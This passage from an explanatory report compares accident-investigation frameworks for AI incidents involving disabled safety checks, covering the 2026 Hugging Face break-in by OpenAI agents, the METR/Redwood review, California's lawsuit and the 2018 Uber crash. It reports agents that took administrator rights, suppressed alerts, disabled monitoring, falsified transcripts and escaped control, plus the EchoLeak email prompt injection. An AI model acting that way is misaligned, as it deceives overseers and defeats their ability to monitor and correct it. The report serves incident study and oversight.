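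Perrow's theory has no investigation procedure and is of little help in establishing who decided what. An investigator might also call an accident "normal" and stop investigating before learning that a review was cancelled.

### FRAM

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from ordinary work that goes well. Safety researcher Erik Hollnagel introduced it in 2004 and published a full guide, *FRAM*, in 2012. He argues that success and failure both come from the adjustments people constantly make to fit the time, tools and information they have. These adjustments usually work, but occasionally several combine to produce a far larger effect than any would alone, which he calls functional resonance.

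An analyst first lists the functions that the work requires and describes each by six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and time limits. The analyst then describes how each function varies in practice, looks at how the variations could combine, and proposes ways to manage them.

In the example, the functions would include muting the monitor, running the test, restoring the monitor and setting up accounts. The analyst would ask how the monitor is normally restored and would learn from the three earlier tests that nobody had a reliable way of doing it. The monitor came back on only when someone happened to notice. An investigator who looked only at the accident would have seen one engineer's lapse.

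Hollnagel treats a bypass as an ordinary adjustment that, on one occasion, led to an accident. This is fair to the engineer who bypassed the check, but it can make a weak rule, or a manager's decision to abandon one, look like just another variation. FRAM diagrams also grow large quickly and do not rank the causes. The method works best where analysts can watch people work and talk to them, which is hard for an outside investigator to arrange after an accident.

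### Comparisons on real accidents

Two studies tested several of these methods on the same accident. In April 2008, six students and their teacher drowned in New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge when the river rose during a guided trip. *Systems-based accident analysis methods* (Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter, 2012) compared AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP, with a separate analyst using each. The results differed significantly. The paper recommended AcciMap for future work, with added failure categories specific to each industry to make maps of different accidents easier to compare.

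In the other accident, a train derailed on faulty points at Grayrigg in north-west England in February 2007, and one passenger died. Staff had missed an inspection of the points that was due five days earlier. In *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2014) analysed the derailment with AcciMap, STAMP and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation model, which is based on the Swiss Cheese Model. They concluded that all three allowed a systems approach. AcciMap and the Australian model presented the findings more concisely, while STAMP followed systems theory more closely.

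Underwood and Waterson also concluded that the Swiss cheese model was still viable, but Kroll and colleagues describe it as an older model that assumes random failure. Both positions can be partly right. The picture of slices suggests chance, but a trained investigator can use the model to look for management decisions and for links between the holes.

Neither study can show which method is most accurate, because nobody has a complete and correct list of an accident's causes to compare the results with. In the New Zealand study, some of the differences may also have come from the analysts rather than the methods. The safest conclusion is that the choice of method affects the findings, so a company that investigates a serious accident with only one method should expect to miss something.

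### Uses in AI

Most work on AI so far consists of demonstrations on paper. Mylius applied STPA to a published scenario in which an AI company uses an agent that it does not fully trust for its own research. He listed 18 hazards, worked out how the company's control actions could become unsafe, and traced four of those unsafe actions to possible causes. One case is a bypass with an organisational cause, in which staff detect an attempt to leak data but delay shutting the system down because the research is urgent and the security team lacks the authority to insist.

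Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. The evidence is limited. The earlier safety argument for the same scenario was only a sketch and was not presented as complete, so it was easy to improve on. He also points out that other systematic methods might have found the same causes, and recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers.

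The best evidence he cites on how much work STPA takes is a 2021 Google pilot study. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that, if caught in advance, "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgement was made with hindsight, and one of the two people who wrote the study also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Still, the study suggests that STPA need not be as slow as its critics fear. A company that has already done an STPA can also reuse its diagram of the control structure for a CAST investigation, which would save time after an accident.

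*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses the same theory to tabulate ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI. It starts with a simple loop, in which people control the system and receive feedback from it, and considers how each part could fail. Several entries describe bypasses and deferrals. For example, a company may relax a safeguard after a quiet period that was due to luck, or depend so heavily on a system that nobody is willing to switch it off.

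They tested the table on an invented case, an intelligence agency whose AI agent looks for bomb threats in chat messages, and found it straightforward to use, but they did not compare it with any other method. They left out systems with several AI agents and the layers of management and regulation above the people operating the system. The table therefore does not cover the cancelled review in the invented example.

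Barrett and colleagues do discuss how controls weaken over time. Following Leveson, they warn against repairing only whatever triggered an accident, because an organisation that let some controls weaken will let others weaken too. They recommend regular audits and a formal risk review whenever someone changes the system. Either could have revealed in time that the monitor was muted.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) presents a framework that divides the causes of accidents involving AI agents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues stress that the term "cognitive errors"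 describes observable behaviour and does not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

Ezell and colleagues tried the framework on EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that outside researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could lead the assistant to disclose confidential data. The team could suggest a cause in each group from public information but could not confirm the details. For instance, they could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. They therefore also specify the records investigators would need.

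In the invented example, the agents' permission to change the database fits under contextual factors, because Ezell and colleagues list excessive access to tools there. The muted monitor has no obvious place in their framework. They drew on methods such as HFACS, but their three groups mostly describe the agent and its surroundings and leave out HFACS's levels for supervisors and the organisation. An investigator could use their framework to explain what the agent did and add AcciMap to explain why nobody stopped it.

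Kroll and colleagues recommend research on STAMP for AI, but they warn that people are more likely to take a more detailed analysis as proof that a system is safe. Any such analysis is valid only within the boundaries the analyst draws. An STPA report that lists hundreds of unsafe actions looks thorough, and a manager under pressure to approve a release may not ask what it left out. The report could then become a reason to skip a later test. Kroll and colleagues also consider it an open question whether the method needs changes for AI, because engineers do not specify a trained model's behaviour step by step.

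### The dispute over "root cause" and "human error"

Shappell and Wiegmann cite estimates that human error contributes to 70 to 80% of aviation accidents, and Rasmussen gives the same range for accident reviews in general. But Rasmussen also gives a reason to doubt what these figures measure. Staff never follow rules to the letter, because the rule writers could not foresee every situation or every other task competing for attention. Civil servants can even strike by "working-according-to-rules". After any accident, an investigator will therefore find someone who broke a rule, usually by doing what everyone normally did.

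A company with hundreds of monitors will probably have a few switched off on any given day, so an investigator who looks for a disabled check after an accident is likely to find one even if it played no part in the accident.

Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that an accident must have a single root cause. In the invented example, correct permissions would have prevented the deletions, and a working monitor would probably have stopped them early. Investigators who call either failure "the root cause" are choosing where to end their analysis, and that choice affects who has to change. Blaming the permissions leads to more training for an engineer, while blaming the cancelled review means managers have to give up some time before the next launch.

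Regulators still use the term "root cause analysis". Ezell and colleagues note that a 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for one after serious incidents but didn't explain how to do it. A company could have met that requirement with a single sentence blaming an engineer's carelessness.

A reasonable counterargument is that if an accident has twenty contributing factors, everyone can claim that their own was minor. Kroll and colleagues accept that complex systems can hide responsibility, but they describe well-run organisations as spreading safety work widely while making clear who is accountable for each decision. A manager who cancels a review can be answerable for that decision even if it was not the only cause of the accident.

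Blame also tends to fall on people who had little control. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice and is blamed for missing its mistake. They call the nurse a "moral crumple zone," Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a faulty system, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. An AI agent could take on the same role. "The agent made a reasoning error" may be true, but like "pilot error" in an airline accident, it leaves out the company's own decisions.

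An investigator can use both terms as prompts for further questions. In the example, the investigator would expand "human error" into a fuller finding: the engineer did not restore the monitor, the ticket had no date, the status page showed green, and managers had cancelled the review that might have caught the lapse.

### Which framework to use

For a serious accident involving a bypass, an investigator could start with an AcciMap, because it is quick to draw and shows which levels of the organisation to examine. The investigator can then use CAST to explain why the most important people and programs acted as they did. A small near miss may need only a list of the safety layers and the hole in each.

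| Framework | When to use it | How it treats a muted monitor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cheese | To show managers which checks were missing | A hole in one layer | Little on why the hole stayed open |
| HFACS | To compare causes across many incidents | A memory failure or violation, plus the supervision behind it | No natural place for an agent's actions |
| AcciMap | To trace one accident up through management | A result of decisions at higher levels | Loose arrows that depend on the analyst |
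| CAST | To learn why people's actions seemed right at the time | A reasonable action that lasted too long, without feedback | Slow, and needs inside access |
| STPA | To look for dangerous bypasses before an accident | An action that needs a clear end point | Managers may take it as proof of safety |
| Normal accident theory | To choose between adding a check and redesigning | One more part of a complex system | No procedure for an investigation |
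| FRAM | To learn how staff really do the work | An everyday adjustment | No ranking of causes |
| Ezell and colleagues' framework | To suggest why an agent acted as it did | No clear category | Little on management decisions |

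## Gathering evidence and building the timeline

Before using any of these frameworks, an investigator needs to find out which checks were working at each moment. The evidence for this starts to disappear within hours. Logs expire, engineers change settings while they repair the fault, and people remember events differently once they know the outcome. The investigator therefore first collects the evidence that will disappear soonest.

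### Preserving logs, weights and settings

The first priority is to stop the harm. Whoever is on duty should then copy the logs of the agents, monitors and network; the settings, including permissions and alert rules; and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which largely determine its behaviour. A developer that keeps training the model without saving a copy loses the version involved in the accident. An engineer who wipes and rebuilds a faulty sandbox destroys the evidence of the fault, so it is better to disconnect and copy the sandbox before repairing it.

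The investigator also has to show that nobody altered the copies. The usual method is to record who made each copy and when, and to compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. If the accident involved agents, the investigator must also check whether they could access the logs. In the Hugging Face case, agents had gained administrator rights by 19 July 2026 over the machines that stored their shared message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Greenblatt and his fellow investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the record much, but they could not rule it out. Sending logs straight to a system that agents cannot write to would avoid this doubt.

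The model's weights matter because a transcript may not show why an agent acted as it did. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a bad action does not prove that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes, and researchers investigating worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. With the weights and a copy of the original environment, investigators can rerun the model, change one condition at a time and see whether the behaviour returns.

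Ezell and colleagues group the information that investigators of agents need under three headings:

- System documentation identifies the model and its version, its standing instructions, and how the developer built it. Access to the system itself is better still.
- Activity logs contain the user's prompts, the agent's actions and its chain of thought.
- Information on tools and environment covers what each tool could do, what permissions the agent had and what it could reach.

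They point out that public incident reports usually lack the most useful material, such as the chain of thought, because it can be sensitive. They therefore recommend that developers keep it and give it to investigators on request. To explain the muted monitor in the previous section's invented example, in which an agent deleted customer records, an investigator would also need the ticket, the history of the alert settings, the message that cancelled the weekly review and the launch calendar.

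### Establishing the state of each check

Investigators should next list every check that was supposed to be active, using design documents, company policy and any promises to customers or regulators. An investigator who starts from the damage will tend to list only the checks that obviously failed. The list should include procedural checks, such as reviews and sign-offs, which leave fewer traces than software checks.

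Each check then gets one of four states for each period:

- **On:** the check was running and covered the work in question.
- **Off:** somebody had muted, skipped or cancelled it, or it had stopped working.
- **Degraded:** it was running, but too slowly or on only part of the work.
- **Alerting but ignored:** it raised an alert and nobody acted in time.

A monitor that raises no alerts may be working or may have failed, so recording it as "on" requires positive evidence, such as a genuine alert or a successful test with a planted fault. Where the evidence doesn't settle whether it was working, the timeline should record its status as "unknown" and give the dates that bound the gap. For example, if a monitor passed a test on 3 May and failed one on 24 May, it stopped working at some point in those three weeks, and its status during an accident on 10 May is unknown.

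Agents may also change the state of a check. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure a month earlier that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A log that names only the account used to make a change may therefore not show whether a person or an agent made it.

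Times need the same care because computers in different places may use different time zones, and some records have no exact times. The Hugging Face transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. The outside investigators reconstructed the times of those actions and tested their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

A row of the timeline can follow this template, filled in here for the invented example:

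| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date, time zone and margin of error | Tuesday, 17:00 UTC, within 5 minutes |
| Event | One action, or one expected action that nobody took | Load test ends; nobody restores the monitor |
| Check and state | On, off, degraded, alerting but ignored, or unknown | Deletion monitor: off since Monday |
| Decision | Who made it, and with what authority | Manager approved the muting with no end date |
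| Knowledge | What that person had seen by then | Ticket reading "restore after test" |
| Pressure | Deadlines, targets or workload, with proof | Engineer due on another project on Wednesday |
| Evidence | Source and degree of confidence | Settings log and ticket; high |

Expected actions need their own rows in the timeline because software rarely records what people failed to do. A timeline built only from logs would show the muting on Monday and the deletions eleven days later, with nothing in between.

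### Decisions, pressure and near misses

For each change of state, the investigator finds out who made it and who was supposed to reverse it. Interviews work best when witnesses are questioned early and separately, before they see a draft timeline and fit their memories to it. Asking "What did the status page show you?" gets a more useful answer than asking "Why didn't you notice?" The investigator then compares the answers with documents from the time. A warning in a chat channel proves that someone sent it, but the investigator still has to find out who read it.

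Claims about pressure need dated evidence too. If a manager's message cancelling the weekly review mentioned the launch, that is good evidence that the launch contributed to the decision. A general recollection that everyone was busy is much weaker evidence.

Near misses, such as the three earlier load tests in the example, belong in the timeline even when they happened months before the accident. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, keeps a public register that could serve as a template for recording such events. It scores each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and on what the agent did to avoid detection (METR, 2026). An investigator of bypasses would also want to record which checks were off.

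Counts of near misses are hard to interpret. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, reports that the complaint contrasts this with 27 incidents the company had made public. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the 80-plus cases were the company's own reports, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will also find more incidents than one that doesn't, so we can't tell from the number alone whether OpenAI is more careless than its competitors.

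### Hindsight and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event, after it has happened, as more predictable than it was. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) measured its effect on judgements about safety. They asked people about a city that had decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge, which could become blocked and cause a flood. They told participants to consider the precaution necessary if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Among people who knew only what the city had known, 24% thought it necessary. Among people who also learned that a flood had occurred, 57% found the city negligent. A third group learned of the flood but was explicitly told to avoid hindsight, and 56% still found the city negligent.

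Outcome bias is the slightly different tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result, even when the result was partly luck. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) had 112 anaesthetists rate the care in cases where patients had been injured. The researchers changed only the severity of the injury. When they turned a temporary injury into a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points.

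Both biases distort investigations of bypasses. The engineer who left the monitor off before the deletions looks careless, but probably nobody raised the issue with the engineers who did the same after the earlier load tests. Outcome bias therefore also leads companies to treat near misses too lightly.

Warning people about hindsight bias made almost no difference in the drawbridge experiment, so investigators need to change how they work. They can write the timeline forwards, giving each person only the information that had reached them by then. They can ask a colleague who doesn't know the outcome to judge the decision from the same documents. They can also explain how events could have ended differently. *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) found that this reduced hindsight bias. Finally, they can count the false alerts, because ignoring an alert is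 more understandable if the team had already received 400 false ones that week than if it was the only one.

None of this excuses someone who ignored a clear written warning. A warning dated before the accident shows what people could have known without hindsight.

### The METR and Redwood Research review

The review of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much an outside investigation depends on access. Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, from METR, carried it out. They first agreed to spend two days at OpenAI's offices in late July 2026, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

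The extra visits improved the evidence considerably. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample would contain too many of the agents that took part. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check that this set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other investigators could easily repeat this test.

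Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The investigators expected the true share to be somewhat higher because their search had missed some cases, and they could not rule out subtler falsification. An investigator should therefore compare an agent's transcript with records from other systems before relying on it.

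Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This was an awkward choice because copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One analysis overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and in one case it did not make clear that the agent had acted deceptively. The investigators did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have. They also said they could not have finished the work in the time available without it. Using a second model from another developer and having people read more randomly chosen passages would have reduced the risk of relying on it.

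The scope was a more serious limitation. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material came from 7 July or later. That left out similar behaviour during training since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions covered the models and what they did, but not OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs or the effectiveness of its safeguards. The review is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it can't establish which checks had failed or who was responsible for them.

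Critics argued that a review on these terms was not independent. OpenAI had set the dates, agreed on the questions and kept the right to redact non-public information, and it could decline to invite anyone after the next incident. Critics also objected that the team was too small and could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model. In a letter dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) accused the company of "taking steps to limit independent accountability" and asked whether it had restricted the investigators' access to information.

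The investigators had disclosed most of these limits themselves. They reported that OpenAI allowed them 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in their private report, and that they had disclosed any other redactions important to their conclusions. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

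As critics have rightly said, OpenAI had too much control for the review to count as fully independent. But the published findings were unflattering to the company, and it widened access when the investigators pointed out gaps. The terms of the review probably limited the range of questions more than they compromised the answers.

### Who can compel evidence

METR had published a more ambitious plan just before the review. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Companies would have to agree to the plan, which would let the researchers run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour.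 METR accepts that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts. At OpenAI, METR's staff got transcripts and interviews but not access to the main model, and they did not study the training.

Some critics want AI accidents examined by an investigator with powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can subpoena records and witnesses. In aviation cases, manufacturers and airlines help the NTSB with technical questions, but the board writes the conclusions. Federal law keeps those conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold evidence. An AI equivalent would need to work faster, because NTSB investigations often take a year or more, and by then a developer may have replaced the model and rebuilt the system around it.

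Congress has considered a narrower measure, a bipartisan House bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. The auditors would be accredited by the Department of Commerce, according to a report on the website of Representative Lieu's office. But an audit examines a system's security in general and may not cover the decisions that led to a particular accident. Senators have also sent OpenAI lists of questions about the break-in, but the company doesn't have to answer unless a committee issues a subpoena.

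The European Union's final Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about reporting than the draft that Ezell and colleagues examined. Developers who sign it commit to giving the EU's AI Office a root-cause analysis of each serious incident, including the inputs and outputs that led to it and any "failures or circumventions of safeguards". They must also report patterns connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. A first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days, and a final one within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

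This comes closer than the American proposals to requiring an account of missing checks. But the Code is voluntary, and the developer writes its own analysis. It is also less clear whether "circumventions" covers a safeguard that managers chose to switch off. The EU's AI Act separately empowers the European Commission to request documents from developers and evaluate models, with independent experts if necessary.

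### California's subpoenas and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* that this was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks.

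In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its precautions, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state claims this violated its Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. It is asking the court to order changes to how OpenAI develops and tests models, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation.

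The complaint also shows the limits of a subpoena. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. He said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published. But the METR and Redwood review didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so it can't resolve the dispute over them.

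No court has tested the allegations, and the state makes them "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has not yet proved them. The claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" is the hardest to judge, because everyone now knows that it happened. Blumenthal's letter quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee, via *Time* magazine, as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. If so, there should be internal messages and incident reports from before July. These would be much better evidence than a remark made after the attack, and if the case goes forward, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce them.

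## Disabled braking and alerts in the 2018 Uber test-car crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee whom Uber called the vehicle operator sat at the wheel to take over if anything went wrong. Of the AI accidents involving disabled safety checks, this one has probably had the fullest independent investigation. The main source is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which covers the car's sensor data, video from inside the car and the operator's phone records.

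### The last six seconds

Uber had added its own software and sensors to a Volvo XC90, including radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. At 9:58 p.m. the car was travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was crossing about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Software's prediction or response |
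|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
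| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alert to the operator; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its speed had fallen nearly 6 mph from its peak, but the car was already slowing for a planned right turn. The NTSB could not tell whether the gradual slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel.

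The sensors tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds, but the software did not recognize that she was walking across the road. It predicted an object's path from its label and its past positions. Each time her label changed, the software discarded those positions and tracked her as a new object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually travel along it. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

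The one-second delay in braking was also part of the design. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber called this "action suppression" and said it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. But the software did not alert the operator when the second began, and the car travelled about 60 feet during that second.

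By then, the car could not avoid Herzberg within Uber's braking limits. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act.

The operator looked down towards the centre console about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had played a television show throughout the trip.

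Video from the car was also misleading, because it made the crash look almost unavoidable. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, but when police tested visibility at the site four nights later, an officer in the car could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away.

### Ordinary faults and missing checks

The accident began with the software misjudging a pedestrian and the operator looking away from the road. Both were ordinary faults that Uber could have foreseen. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and it used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for people crossing mid-block. The NTSB accepts that software under development will make mistakes, so it expects developers to have other protection in place.

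The operator's lapse is an example of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation very poorly and get worse at it as failures become rarer. The operator was herself a safety check, so Uber needed other checks to catch both her lapses and the software's errors.

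The car came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. They worked when a person drove but switched off whenever Uber's software took over. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake unit had no way to prioritize between commands from Volvo's system and Uber's.

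These were real engineering problems, and Volvo had helped Uber arrange the shutdown. The bypass was therefore authorised, but the measures meant to compensate for it were inadequate. Uber's own emergency braking was in some respects weaker than the system it replaced, and the company relied on the operator where it fell short. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had changed its radars' frequency and worked out with Volvo which system would have priority. It could probably have made these changes earlier if it had been willing to delay testing.

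Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat ready to drive, and the other used a laptop to record unusual events. Uber combined the jobs in September and October, after installing tablets in the cars. It said the tablets made recording simple enough for one person and that the change allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators.

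Uber may not have seen removing the second operator as removing a safety check, because that person's official job was to take notes. The NTSB points out that a second person could also spot hazards and remind the driver to pay attention. The change also gave the remaining operator more to do, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. An investigator who listed the car's safety checks from job descriptions alone could easily leave out the second operator.

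A camera in each Uber test car filmed the operator, but managers reviewed the video infrequently, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found that 18 operators had broken the ban on phones. Uber's policy was to fire anyone who used a phone while operating a car, but it fired nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that, before the crash, anyone had reviewed videos of the operator involved. Its report gives no reason from Uber for reviewing so few videos.

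**Safety management.** Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations had the safety manager's duties but no experience in safety management. The division had therefore never built a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The NTSB records no engineering reason for this gap.

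### A worked Swiss cheese and HFACS analysis

The table below lists the holes from a Swiss cheese analysis and the HFACS level of each. The NTSB used neither method, so the levels are an interpretation of its findings.

| Check | State on the night | Who decided | HFACS level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's emergency braking and alert | Degraded: delayed and limited | Uber, in designing the software | Organisational influences |
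| Volvo's collision warning and braking | Off during automated driving | Uber, with Volvo's help | Organisational influences |
| Operator watching the road | Degraded: looking down for long periods | The operator | Unsafe acts |
| Second operator | Off since autumn 2017 | Uber, to run more cars | Organisational influences |
| Review of in-car video | Degraded: rare | Managers of the test centres | Unsafe supervision |
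| Safety management system | Never set up | Leaders of Uber's self-driving division | Organisational influences |
| State approval of test plans | Never set up | Arizona's state government | None |

Only one of the seven holes in the table opened that night. The others had existed for months or longer, and a different operator might have looked away on a different evening. The table omits automation complacency, a precondition in HFACS, because it is a condition that weakened a check.

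Some of these classifications are debatable. Watching television at the wheel was clearly a violation, but whether it was routine or exceptional is less clear. Uber rarely checked for phone use but still found 18 offenders, which suggests that it may have been common. However, Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody can calculate what share of operators broke the rule. The removal of the second operator could also come under supervision, since supervisors normally decide who works together. It is under organisational influences here because the change was company policy.

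### What the analysis leaves unexplained

The table lists the checks separately, but several depended on the same person. Uber's engineers could hold back the brakes because an operator was there to intervene. She was also the main backup for the disabled Volvo systems, and other managers had left her to do the job alone. Her distraction was therefore a common cause of failure in several layers, which an AcciMap would have shown.

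The table also doesn't explain why each decision seemed reasonable at the time. Most of the reasons in the NTSB report are ones Uber gave after the crash, and they may be tidier than the original discussions. A CAST investigator would want to know who approved turning off Volvo's safety systems, whether anyone had suggested changing the radar frequency, and whether the engineers who designed the braking delay knew how rarely managers checked the operators. Uber's wish to run more cars suggests commercial pressure, but the report doesn't show how strong it was.

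The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) has no level above the company, so it does not cover Arizona's lack of a requirement that Uber submit a safety plan before testing with an operator in the car. The software also discarded a pedestrian's past positions. An analyst can classify that flaw only by tracing it to a human decision, and the available evidence does not show who made the decision or why.

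Finally, the table gives every hole the same weight. Volvo's simulations suggest that its braking system would usually have prevented the collision, but it is less certain what a safety department would have changed.

### The warning before the crash

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed executives and lawyers about safety problems. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes him as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". He also criticised the operators' behaviour and proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

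The evidence that he sent this warning is fairly good. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that The Information, a technology news site, published the email after checking it with current and former Uber employees. The NTSB does not mention it.

Miller's figures are harder to confirm. Damage every other day would mean about 14 cases in February alone, but Uber's records list only 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of those, another vehicle hit the test car. Miller may have counted minor scrapes or damage during manual driving, in which case both figures could be right.

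His proposal is stronger evidence than his count because it shows that at least one manager saw the value of a second operator before the crash. The NTSB's criticism of that decision was therefore not merely hindsight. Five days was little time to retrain staff and change the cars, but Uber could have paused testing.

### Probable cause and aftermath

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

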